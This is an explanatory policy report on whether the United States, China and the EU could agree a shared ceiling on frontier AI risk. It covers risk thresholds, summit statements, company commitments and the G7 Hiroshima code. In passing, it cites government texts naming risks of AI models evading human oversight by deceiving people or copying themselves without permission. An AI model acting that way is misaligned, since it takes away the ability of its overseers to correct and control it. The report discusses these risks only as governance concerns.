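# Positions of the United States, China and the European Union on a shared frontier AI risk ceiling

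## What a shared ceiling on frontier AI risk would have to settle

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies build them, mostly in the United States and China, and sell them across much of the world. Governments worry most about large-scale harms, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. They also worry about loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system.

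A risk ceiling is a limit on how much frontier AI risk is acceptable. Unlike a statement of concern, it obliges a developer or a government to act if the limit is exceeded. A shared ceiling would be one that the United States, China and the European Union all accept, and as of December 2026 there isn't one.

Other dangerous industries commonly have risk ceilings. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives two examples. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's risk of death unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. AI companies had nothing comparable in 2024, and mostly still don't. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert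 review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that their safety frameworks typically contain no explicit numerical risk limits.

### Why one country's tolerance is another country's problem

The worst accident at a nuclear plant would mainly harm people who live near it, so American regulators count the risk to individuals within one mile of the plant and to the population within 50 miles. Frontier AI risk has no obvious geographic boundary, as Koessler and colleagues point out, because companies offer their services globally and a cyberattack can hit any connected system. If the United States or China tolerates a given yearly chance of catastrophe, people in other countries bear that risk too, with no vote on it and a smaller share of the profits. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) describes a "barrel effect", in which a regulatory gap in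 any single country could grow into a risk for all of them, just as a barrel holds water only up to its shortest stave.

Competition makes this worse. Under earlier versions of its voluntary safety policy, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, promised to bring its own models' risk down to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It dropped that promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), arguing that if one careful developer paused while the rest went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic also wants countries to harmonise their rules, including their standards of evidence. The company has an obvious interest in arguing against restraining itself alone, but its premise that the total risk depends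 on what all developers do is hard to dispute.

International law offers limited guidance on activities in one state that endanger another. The *Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), by the UN's International Law Commission, expressly cover "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm", which fairly describes what people fear from frontier AI. Under the articles, the state where the activity takes place must authorise it in advance and assess the harm it could do abroad. If there is a risk of significant harm, it must notify the states likely to be affected and wait up to six months for their reply. If consultations fail, it may still let the activity go ahead, provided it takes those states' interests into account.

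The articles are not in force. They apply only to harm caused through an activity's "physical consequences", and it is unclear whether that would include harm from a pathogen that a model helped someone make. A state may also withhold information vital to its national security or to protecting its industrial secrets, which probably covers most of what other states would want to know about its frontier AI.

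In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that states already have a duty to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. They base this duty on the right to life and the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delay where harm may be irreversible. They concede that lawyers still debate the principle's exact contours and that scientists have reached no consensus on whether the threat is real. A diplomat could use the argument, but it seems unlikely that a government would feel bound by it.

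### The four parts of a ceiling

An agreement would have to settle which harms the ceiling covers, what level it sets, who measures the risk, and what happens when someone exceeds the ceiling.

Koessler and colleagues argue that a limit must specify a period, a territory and a rule about causes, as well as the harms it covers. A 12-month period suits the business year but would exclude a biological weapons programme that can take several years. A rule that counts only direct effects would cover an attack carried out with a model's help but not job losses caused by AI. Governments could easily disagree on these choices. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) gives the example of signatories who differ on how to weigh mass unemployment against the danger from rogue AI systems.

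The level is a political choice, and countries choose differently even where the engineering is well understood. According to *upper bounds on tolerable uncertainty and risk*, a compilation of safety limits on the forum LessWrong, the United States sets the limit for damage to a reactor core at 1 in 10,000 per year, while France and Russia set it at 1 in 100,000. Limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people vary far more, from 1 in a million per year to 1 in 100 billion across the various industries and jurisdictions that Koessler and colleagues cover. But many regulators use the same limit for the risk to a single individual, 1 in a million per year, and seem to have arrived at it largely by copying one another, so some convergence is possible without a treaty.

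Measurement is currently the weakest part. There are few past incidents to learn from, so estimates rest on modelling and expert judgment. Relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about would-be attackers and society's weak points. Anyone who has to keep risk below a set number also has a reason to underestimate it. One remedy Koessler and colleagues suggest is to split a scenario into steps, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, and have a different assessor estimate each step so that no single assessor can steer the result. Rival states have the same incentive, and they also keep secrets from each other. Having an international expert council make the estimates would help only partly because, as *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* notes, the signatories might be more or less cautious than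 the council.

A shared ceiling would have to settle what happens when it is breached. In the company frameworks that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares, Meta stops development at its highest risk level, while NVIDIA has staff complete a detailed risk assessment, which an independent committee, such as the company's own AI ethics committee, must approve. Both companies refer to thresholds, and two governments could likewise sign a text that sets thresholds while agreeing on very little about what must follow when one is crossed.

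### Four forms of limit

The most direct form of ceiling is a limit on the probability of harm. For example, it might cap how many percentage points a model may add to the yearly chance of a cyberattack that costs more than a certain amount. The probability of harm is what people care about, but it is very hard to estimate.

A capability threshold replaces the probability with a testable measure of what a model can do. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Testers can check for this ability with some confidence. The result doesn't account for how many people want such a weapon or how well society can defend itself, so it shows that harm is possible but not how likely it is.

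Compute thresholds are cruder still. They are based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which a developer can forecast before training starts. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk (in EU law, a large-scale risk specific to the most advanced general-purpose models) if its training used more than 10^25 operations. A 2023 US order, since revoked, set its reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. Koessler and colleagues would use compute thresholds only to pick out models for closer inspection, not to decide whether a model is safe enough.

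A categorical ban sets no tolerable amount. The precedents are the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces the campaign for AI "red lines" to that tradition. Enforcing a ban would still require measurement. The same paper observes that a phrase such as "meaningful uplift" towards a biological weapon identifies the right concern but specifies no quantity, so enforcers could not apply it consistently.

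In practice these forms work best in combination. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, triggers a requirement for its developer to maintain a certain level of cybersecurity. Risk modelling suggests that this keeps the chance of economic damage on the order of $500 million below 1% a year. The acceptable probability is set first, and engineers then work from the test score. The EU's approach leaves developers to define their own tiers of capability or risk in advance. Combining the forms appeals to negotiators because two governments might accept the same test score while disagreeing about the probability behind it, though their agreement would last only until someone wanted to change the test.

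### Adding up the risk

Suppose there are ten frontier developers in the world and each runs a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The numbers are illustrative. If the ten risks are independent, the chance that at least one catastrophe happens in a given year is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10 ≈ 0.001

or about 1 in 1,000. Over ten years it comes to about 1 in 100. If the risks are correlated, say because all ten companies rely on the same flawed safety technique, the yearly figure is lower, and in the extreme case where they all fail together it falls back to 1 in 10,000. It cannot go above 1 in 1,000, since that is simply the sum.

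So "1 in 10,000" is not yet a ceiling. One has to know what it applies to:

- **Each model.** If each of the ten developers releases four models a year and every model gets its own allowance, the total is about 1 in 250.
- **Each developer.** The total is about 1 in 1,000, and it rises whenever a new company reaches the frontier.
- **The whole world.** The total stays at 1 in 10,000, but an even split leaves each developer only 1 in 100,000, and somebody has to decide on the split.

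Only the last of these limits the public's exposure to risk, and it is also the hardest to negotiate. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* treats a developer's risk tolerance as a budget, so the company can allocate more to coding ability, for example, and less to something else. Under a worldwide ceiling, governments would have to divide a budget among companies, and the first question would be how much goes to American developers and how much to Chinese ones.

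A single authority can merge separate risk limits into one fairly easily, as American rocket regulation shows. The regulator used to set separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. To simplify licensing, it replaced them with a combined limit of 100 in a million, which barely changed the total risk allowed. No regulator has that kind of authority over AI developers in several countries.

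Many developers also measure marginal risk, the risk a new model adds relative to some baseline, which hides the total risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the growing use of this measure, with baselines that include human performance, the company's previous model or a competitor's. If each company compares its new model with the last one a rival released, every step can look small while the absolute risk climbs. There is a reasonable case for using marginal risk where the danger existed before AI, as with cyberattacks, but everyone would need the same fixed baseline, which they currently lack. Methods for adding up different kinds of harm, such as economic damage from hacking and deaths from a pathogen, are also undeveloped.

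### How each party commits itself

A ceiling is worth only as much as the instrument that carries it, and the three parties use very different instruments.

| Party | Instrument | Does it bind developers? | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Executive order | Only as far as the president already has the power | The president, at once |
| United States | Federal statute | Yes | Congress, normally with the president's signature |
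| United States | Treaty | Usually only after Congress passes a statute to carry it out | In practice the president, after the notice period |
| United States | Voluntary commitment | No | Any participant |
| European Union | Regulation | Yes, in every member state | Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal |
| European Union | Code of practice | No, but following it helps a developer show compliance with a regulation | The Commission, without a vote in Parliament |
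| China | Party decision or government action plan | Not directly; it guides officials | The leadership |
| China | National standard | Only if it is a mandatory one | The standards authorities |
| China | Ministry rule | Yes | The ministry |
| China | Law | Yes | The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee |

An American executive order is the quickest of these to make and to undo. An order has the force of law only where it rests on power that the Constitution or Congress has given the president, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders*. A new president can revoke a predecessor's orders immediately but cannot repeal a statute alone, according to *What Can President Trump “Undo”?, & More from CRS*, the Federation of American Scientists' summary of the service's work. Two-thirds of the Senate must consent before the United States joins a treaty, but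 presidents have left treaties without asking the Senate, as George W. Bush did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

Voluntary commitments are weaker still, because they can be abandoned without repealing a law. In October 2026 the White House and several leading AI companies released a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Londono (2026) describes in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path towards self-regulation.

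The EU is the slowest of the three to change course, because amending a regulation takes a Commission proposal and the agreement of both Parliament and the Council. The Commission can change some details more quickly by itself, such as the AI Act's compute threshold, unless Parliament or the Council objects.

In China, a commitment's legal status is a poor guide to how long it will last. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of 2025 is non-binding guidance, and the authorities could replace it without a vote. But ministries and companies take their direction from the party leadership, so a non-binding plan may well outlast a law if the leadership cares more about the plan. Outsiders have little means of telling which commitments the leadership cares about.

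If the United States adopted a shared ceiling through an executive order, China through an action plan and the EU through a regulation, only the EU would be unable to withdraw quickly.

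## The summits of 2023 and 2024 and the promise to set thresholds

The United States, China and the EU first signed a joint statement on frontier AI in November 2023, at a summit hosted by the British government at Bletchley Park. Six months later, in Seoul, the United States and the EU signed a promise to work on thresholds for severe risk, but China did not. Proposals for these thresholds were due before a third summit, in Paris in February 2025, but there were still none when that summit ended.

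### A threshold for reporting

Two days before the Bletchley summit opened, President Joe Biden signed an order requiring the Commerce Department to collect information on the largest AI models. *Executive Order 14110* (2023) set the reporting threshold at 10^26 operations of training computation, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A company above the threshold had to report its current and planned training, who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how it protected them from theft. It also had to report the model's results in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour. Owners of computing clusters had to report any that could perform 10^20 operations per second. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would reach 10^26 operations in just under 12 days.

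The order also used the term "dual-use foundation models" for the models that worried the government. Its examples were models that could substantially help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, could automate powerful cyberattacks, or could evade human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses, so the definition depended on what the model could do without them rather than on how likely it was to cause harm.

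These reporting rules set no limit on how dangerous a model could be. Companies were to submit test results, following guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had yet to write. Until it did, they had to submit the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication, among other things. A company that found its model was alarmingly good at designing pathogens would have met the requirement by reporting that result. The government might have used the information to set a limit later.

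The order allowed for cooperation with China but also included precautions against it. Biden wanted to promote AI safety principles with other nations, "including our competitors". He also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks.

### What all three endorsed at Bletchley

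The EU and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the summit's declaration. In the UK government's text of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, which could result from deliberate misuse or "unintended issues of control". They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

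This partly settled which harms a ceiling might cover, but not its level, because the signatories didn't say how likely a catastrophe would have to be before they acted. They agreed that countries could, where appropriate, classify risks "based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", and acknowledged that their approaches might differ. A shared ceiling needs at least one classification that is the same in every country.

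The declaration said developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, and encouraged them to be transparent in a way that suited the context. It did not say what should happen to a model that tested badly. As practical follow-up, the signatories agreed to support a network for scientific research on frontier AI safety and to meet again in 2024.

Still, all three had acknowledged the risk of loss of control in writing, and governments that deny a risk won't negotiate a limit on it. China had launched its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks earlier. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, describes this as a familiar pattern: Beijing starts a domestic version of an idea, in the Party's own vocabulary, before joining the international one. If that is right, a separate Chinese text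 is weak evidence that China rejects what other countries are proposing.

On the summit's second day, a smaller group of governments and companies issued a statement on testing, which the UK government published as *Safety Testing* (2023). The United States, nine other countries and the EU joined it, along with companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Neither China nor any Chinese company was in the group, although China had agreed with the United States and the EU the day before that frontier AI could be catastrophic.

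### The promise in Seoul

South Korea and Britain held the next summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders adopted a general declaration on the first day, and the Prime Minister of Canada (2024) lists the same ten countries and the EU as signatories. The promise about thresholds came from a larger meeting of ministers the next day, at which twenty-seven countries and the EU signed the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024).

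The ministers planned to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations", and to define the capabilities that could pose such a risk. They would work with companies, civil society and academics, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit, but they did not promise to adopt any threshold. The British government, in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, announced this as an agreement to develop "shared risk thresholds". The ministers' text does not describe the thresholds as shared, and it refers to governments setting up frameworks for managing risk in their "respective jurisdictions". A country could therefore have kept its commitment by helping to write a proposal and then setting its own policy.

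The ministers were more specific about harms than the leaders at Bletchley had been. They recognised that a model could pose a severe risk if it could meaningfully assist "non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. The other severe risk they described was a model able or inclined to evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people, or by copying and adapting itself without permission. These passages omit cyberattacks, a particular concern at Bletchley. They also omit anything a government might do with a model itself, since the weapons clause covers only non-state actors. Leaving out governments' own use probably made the text easier to sign, but it would matter a great deal in talks between the United States and China, which worry about each other's governments at least as much as about terrorists.

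The phrase "meaningfully assist" is also as vague as "meaningful uplift".

A harder problem is that a threshold of this kind, even once found, would not set a risk ceiling. It describes the risk before safeguards, while a ceiling has to limit the risk that remains after them. Suppose the ministers had agreed that a model poses a severe risk if it can talk an untrained person through making a nerve agent. The developer of such a model would then need "appropriate mitigations", such as a filter that blocks the relevant questions. The threshold would not determine whether the filter is good enough if one determined user in a thousand can get past it. Governments would have known which models to look at, but they would still have had to agree on how much danger to accept.

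The statement contained more on measurement. The signatories recognised that they had a growing role in promoting credible external evaluations of models developed in their jurisdictions. They also planned to work together on testing guidelines and to share best practices and evaluation datasets through their AI safety institutes, the government bodies that several countries were setting up to test models. Common test data would have been useful for a ceiling at any level, but China had no claim to any of it because it had not signed the statement.

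According to the UK government, people from China's government, companies, universities and civil society attended the Seoul summit in person, and China took part in the ministers' discussion of AI safety. Britain said it looked forward to "continued engagement" but did not explain why China was not among the signatories. China may have objected to the content, or to a process it had little part in designing. The public documents don't establish which, and the reason matters for anyone hoping to bring China into a later agreement.

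### What the companies called intolerable

The day before the ministers signed, 16 companies agreed to considerably stronger commitments. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft from the United States, Mistral from the EU and Zhipu from China. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), available as an unofficial archive copy from AGORA, requires each company to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. It adds to earlier voluntary promises, including the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct.

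The framework must set out thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The company has to explain how it chose them, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and monitor how close its models are to the thresholds. It must also have a process to follow if a model reaches one. It may continue developing and deploying that model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

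This is the only text of the period that has all four parts of a ceiling, at least in outline, and the only one that could stop a frontier model. But each company decides for itself what counts as severe, where the threshold lies and whether its own model has crossed it. Outside evaluators and governments contribute only "as appropriate", so two companies could fully comply while accepting very different amounts of risk.

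The wording also leaves some doubt about what a threshold measures. The companies first describe a threshold as the point where a risk would be intolerable without safeguards, but when deciding whether to go ahead, they compare it with the risk that remains after safeguards. This works if the threshold is a level of estimated risk, because a good filter lowers the estimate. But the companies may also define thresholds by capability, and a filter doesn't remove the underlying model's capabilities. A model that can explain nerve agents would then either stay over the threshold permanently or count as under it for as long as the company believes its filter works, which a company with a product to launch will be inclined to believe.

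The companies' approaches "may evolve", provided the companies publish their reasons. That arguably covers Anthropic's 2026 decision to stop promising that it would keep risk at an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Companies can also withhold details from the public if publishing them would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit, but they should still share them with trusted parties such as their home governments.

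The commitments could have been more than self-regulation, because they said that companies should set their thresholds with input from their home governments, as appropriate, and that the thresholds should "align with relevant international agreements to which their home governments are party". If the United States, China and the EU ever agreed on a ceiling, the signatories would already have accepted that their thresholds should fit it. These provisions were hard to use in 2024 because governments were aiming to have proposals ready before the Paris summit and companies had to publish their thresholds by then, so companies were writing them while there was still no agreement to align them with.

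Most of the reactions that the British government collected in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* were congratulations. Yi Zeng, who directs the Center for Long-term AI in China, said that thresholds need to be interoperable, which was the most useful point for a shared ceiling. Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models and said that regulation would obviously have to accompany it.

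Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments. According to Singer, the organisers had approached others, and their absence didn't necessarily reflect a lack of interest. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a domestic set of Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments under an industry alliance that China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology guides. Some of the language is identical to that of the Seoul commitments. The Chinese companies also promised red-teaming and openness about what their models can and can't do, and went further than the Seoul commitments on data security and open-source models.

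The Chinese version leaves out the part that resembles a ceiling, since it has no red lines and no steps to take if one is crossed. Singer suggests that the Chinese government wanted to show that it was embracing AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies, and that red lines might have looked too restrictive. This is an inference about motives. An encouraging number of companies had made safety promises by the end of 2024, but about half of them had promised nothing about when to stop.

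### What Washington and Beijing agreed without the EU

A week before the Seoul summit, on 14 May 2024, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their governments' first official talks on AI. Biden and President Xi Jinping had agreed to the talks when they met in California the previous November. The American delegation came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. The Chinese delegation came from five government bodies, including the ministries for foreign affairs, science and industry, and from the Communist Party's foreign affairs office, so the officials who would have to carry out an agreement were well represented.

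The two sides issued separate accounts. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) described the talks as "candid and constructive" and said American officials raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. According to the Chinese account, which the state broadcaster CGTN published as *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), China objected to American "restrictions and repression" in AI. China also expressed support for a global framework and standards for AI governance, with the United Nations as the main channel, according to the same account.

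Neither account contains a threshold, a specific dangerous capability or a date for another meeting. China-US Focus reported in *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) that the meeting led to no concrete decisions or joint statement, and that nobody had expected any. The talks didn't bring a common limit any closer, though talks like these can still be worth having because officials who have met find it easier to call each other in an emergency.

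The two governments got on better at the UN, where the questions were less contentious. On 21 March 2024, the General Assembly adopted an American-led resolution, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems*, without a vote. The resolution is mostly about using AI for development. But in a passage quoted by IISD, a sustainable development research institute, it also calls on states and others "to refrain from or cease the use" of AI systems that can't comply with human rights law or that pose "undue risks" to human rights. Formally, this sets a limit and a consequence for crossing it, but it applies to using a system rather than training it, "undue" is vague, and General Assembly resolutions don't bind states.

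On 1 July, the UN adopted China's resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024). It addresses the "AI divide", meaning unequal access to the technology, and proposes shared knowledge, funding and training for developing countries. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) notes that it doesn't cover military uses. More than 140 countries sponsored the resolution, and the United States supported it. ABC News reported in *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, thanked the Americans for their "positive role" and then strongly criticised an American proposal to restrict investment in Chinese AI. Each government could support the other's resolution because neither resolution would have slowed its own companies.

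The firmest commitment between the United States and China came in November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Singer, writing two months later, treats it as the one exception to a lack of progress between the two countries on frontier AI. It takes the form of a categorical ban, but it restricts only how the two armed forces may use AI, not what companies may build. It had no provision for verification, which would be difficult because neither country is likely to show the other how it commands its nuclear forces. Each country also had its own good reasons to want humans in charge. The agreement shows that the two leaders could accept an absolute limit when they gave up little, but it is weak evidence that they would accept one that required major concessions.

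Set against the four parts of a ceiling, the texts look like this:

| Text | Who accepted it | Harms | Level | Who measures | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | United States | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | None; the compute threshold only triggers reporting | The company | A report to the government |
| Bletchley Declaration | All three | Misuse and loss of control | None | Mainly developers | Unspecified |
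| Seoul Ministerial Statement | United States and EU | Chemical and biological weapons, evasion of oversight | Proposals due before Paris | Developers and external evaluators | "Appropriate" safeguards |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 companies, later 20 | Severe risks, as each company defines them | Each company's own | The company, with outside input | No development or deployment, in the extreme |
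| American-led UN resolution | UN members, without a vote | Violations of human rights | "Undue" risk | Unspecified | A call to stop using the system |
| Chinese-led UN resolution | UN members | Unequal access to AI | None | Unspecified | Help for developing countries |
| Biden–Xi nuclear statement | United States and China | Nuclear use without a human decision | Zero | Unspecified | Unspecified |

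Governments agreed most easily on harms. Among the texts about frontier models, only the companies' commitments required anyone to set a risk threshold, and each company was to set its own.

### What became of the promise in Paris

Governments were supposed to consider proposals for thresholds at the Paris summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. In its *Policy Recommendations for the AI Action Summit*, the Brussels think tank CFG urged states to agree on interim risk thresholds there, drawing on the practice of other safety-critical industries.

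Governments agreed on no thresholds at the Paris summit. The closing statement, in the copy that the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published, doesn't contain the word "threshold". The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety, and said "we note the voluntary commitments launched there". Their own priorities were access to AI, innovation, jobs, energy and sustainable development. *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, an article in Transformer, said that Paris had ignored the Seoul promises entirely. The article is hostile, but the closing statement supports its claim on thresholds.

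The French hosts replaced "safety" in the summit's name with "action", by which they meant adoption of AI, as CSIS explains in *France's AI Action Summit*. The programme included no follow-up on the frameworks that companies had promised to publish by that week, according to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*.

American policy had changed as well. President Donald Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. That ended the order's reporting duty and its 10^26 threshold. Three weeks later in Paris, Vice President JD Vance gave a speech that put AI opportunity ahead of AI safety. Neither the United States nor Britain, which had started the summit series, signed the summit's statement.

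The threshold promise was weak from the start. The ministers in Seoul gave no particular institution the job of drafting proposals and did not say what would happen if none appeared. The new US administration is hard to blame for the promise's failure, because Biden was in office for all but three weeks of the time available.

China and the EU signed the Paris text, which contained no thresholds, but the United States did not. At the previous summit, the United States and the EU had signed the text about thresholds without China. Of the three, only the EU signed at all three summits.

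The companies did somewhat better than the governments. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, cites a civil society tracker which found that six of the original 16 companies had fully met their commitments by the Paris deadline, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. MLex (2025) reported that four more companies had joined just before the summit, the American firms Nvidia and Magic and the Chinese firms MiniMax and 01.AI. That made three Chinese signatories, but DeepSeek, which had startled the industry with a new model weeks earlier, was not among them.

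By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, according to the evaluation group METR in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the 12 are American, and the others come from Canada, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. METR's list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows no published framework from the three Chinese signatories or from Mistral, the only signatory based in the EU.

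## The G7 Hiroshima process as common ground between the United States and the EU

Two days before the Bletchley summit opened, the United States and the EU accepted a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that build the most advanced AI systems. They did so through the G7, a group of seven rich democracies (the United States, Japan, Germany, France, Britain, Italy and Canada) in which the EU also takes part. China isn't a member. Unlike the threshold promise made in Seoul, the code is still in use. Between June and September 2026, 31 organisations reported on how they apply it.

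G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in Hiroshima in May 2023. Brookings, a Washington think tank, describes it as a response to the rapid spread of generative AI. On 30 October, the leaders welcomed 11 guiding principles and a longer code of conduct that turns them into 11 actions (G7, 2023). Digital ministers endorsed the whole package that December. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, call the package the first of its kind agreed by G7 leaders.

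### What the code covers

The first six actions in the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* matter most for frontier risk. Other parts, such as those on watermarking, copyright and the climate crisis, have little to do with catastrophe.

Before release, developers should test a system at several checkpoints in a secure environment, using both their own testers and independent outsiders. After release, they should watch for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse, for example by paying outsiders who find flaws. They should publish a report with each significant new release, including the results of red-teaming on whether the model was fit to leave development. They should also share information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards, adopt a risk management policy, and protect model weights against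 theft, including theft by their own staff.

The code's list of harms is wider than the one ministers agreed on in Seoul almost seven months later. It covers CBRN weapons development "including for non-state actors", so it doesn't exclude misuse by governments as the Seoul text did. It also lists interference with critical infrastructure, a chain reaction that affects an entire city, and offensive hacking, with the caveat that hacking capabilities can be useful for defence and might belong in a product. It covers loss of control only in part, listing the risk of models copying themselves or training other models but not mentioning models that deceive the people overseeing them.

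The code comes closest to a risk ceiling in its preamble, which says that organisations should not develop or deploy systems in ways that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights, and are thus not acceptable". But the G7 never defined "substantial". Suppose a model adds 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic that kills a million people. One developer might call the risk substantial because it averages 100 deaths a year, while another might call it remote because the pandemic is so unlikely. Both could say they were following the code. Elsewhere the code says that systems should not pose "unreasonable risks", which is no clearer.

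The G7 seems to have intended the code as a stopgap. Developers were to follow it "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches", and each jurisdiction could implement the actions in its own way.

### What companies report, and what they leave out

The G7 also promised in the code to develop monitoring tools. In 2024, under Italy's presidency, it gave this job to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, according to the British government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). The OECD launched a reporting framework on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. According to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*, 13 companies committed to take part at the start. Six were American (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft,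 OpenAI and Salesforce), seven were Japanese and none was European.

Participating organisations fill in a questionnaire based on the code's 11 actions, and the OECD publishes their answers in full, under their names. It published the first 19 reports in April 2025, as it announced in *A milestone in international AI transparency*, and had published 25 by the end of the year.

A second version followed in May 2026, with simpler questions and separate tracks for model developers, application developers and organisations that only deploy AI. The OECD (2026) wanted to attract smaller firms, and it did. At the launch, about 50 organisations pledged to report, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, but also the Paris public transport operator and a preparatory school. Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI were not among them, though Anthropic and Google had reported in 2025 and some of the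 four may have reported since the launch. Having more participants doesn't necessarily mean better coverage of frontier AI.

In OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, three of the organisation's staff list the questionnaire's seven themes:

- risk identification and evaluation
- risk management and information security
- transparency reporting
- organisational governance and incident management
- content authentication and provenance
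- research and investment
- advancing human and global interests

No theme specifically covers how much risk is acceptable. The OECD's first analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, drew on 20 of the 2025 reports, and its main findings concern methods. Many organisations described adversarial testing and AI-assisted tools for understanding how a model behaves. According to the OECD's summary, organisations varied widely in which risks worried them and in how they identified and evaluated risks. A reader can learn from this that a company red-teams its models, but not necessarily which test result would stop a release.

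Adding a question about acceptable risk would be easy, but most companies probably couldn't answer it well. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the safety policies that developers publish for themselves, where one would expect them to state how much risk they accept. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, often because its thresholds relied on subjective words like "severe" or "acceptable". Most also scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks.

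The OECD does not endorse or certify the reports that participants submit, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*. Brookings considers the Hiroshima process uniquely appealing for building consensus, but recommends stronger verification and more clarity about who the reports are for.

### How close the code is to EU and American rules

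CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, compared the new questionnaire with the EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice in June 2026. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* reports that 80% of the questions refer to requirements that the EU regime covers, and that 58% of those, or about 46% of all questions, show strong or partial alignment. This overlap could let companies reuse some of their paperwork.

CeSIA's figures are weaker evidence of a shared limit, because they show how much of the questionnaire has a counterpart in EU rules, not how much of the EU rules has a counterpart in the questionnaire. The EU Code of Practice requires developers to define measurable tiers of capability or risk in advance, and to include a safety margin when they judge a risk acceptable. The Hiroshima code has no equivalent requirements. The OECD also warns that a report does not count as compliance with any other framework.

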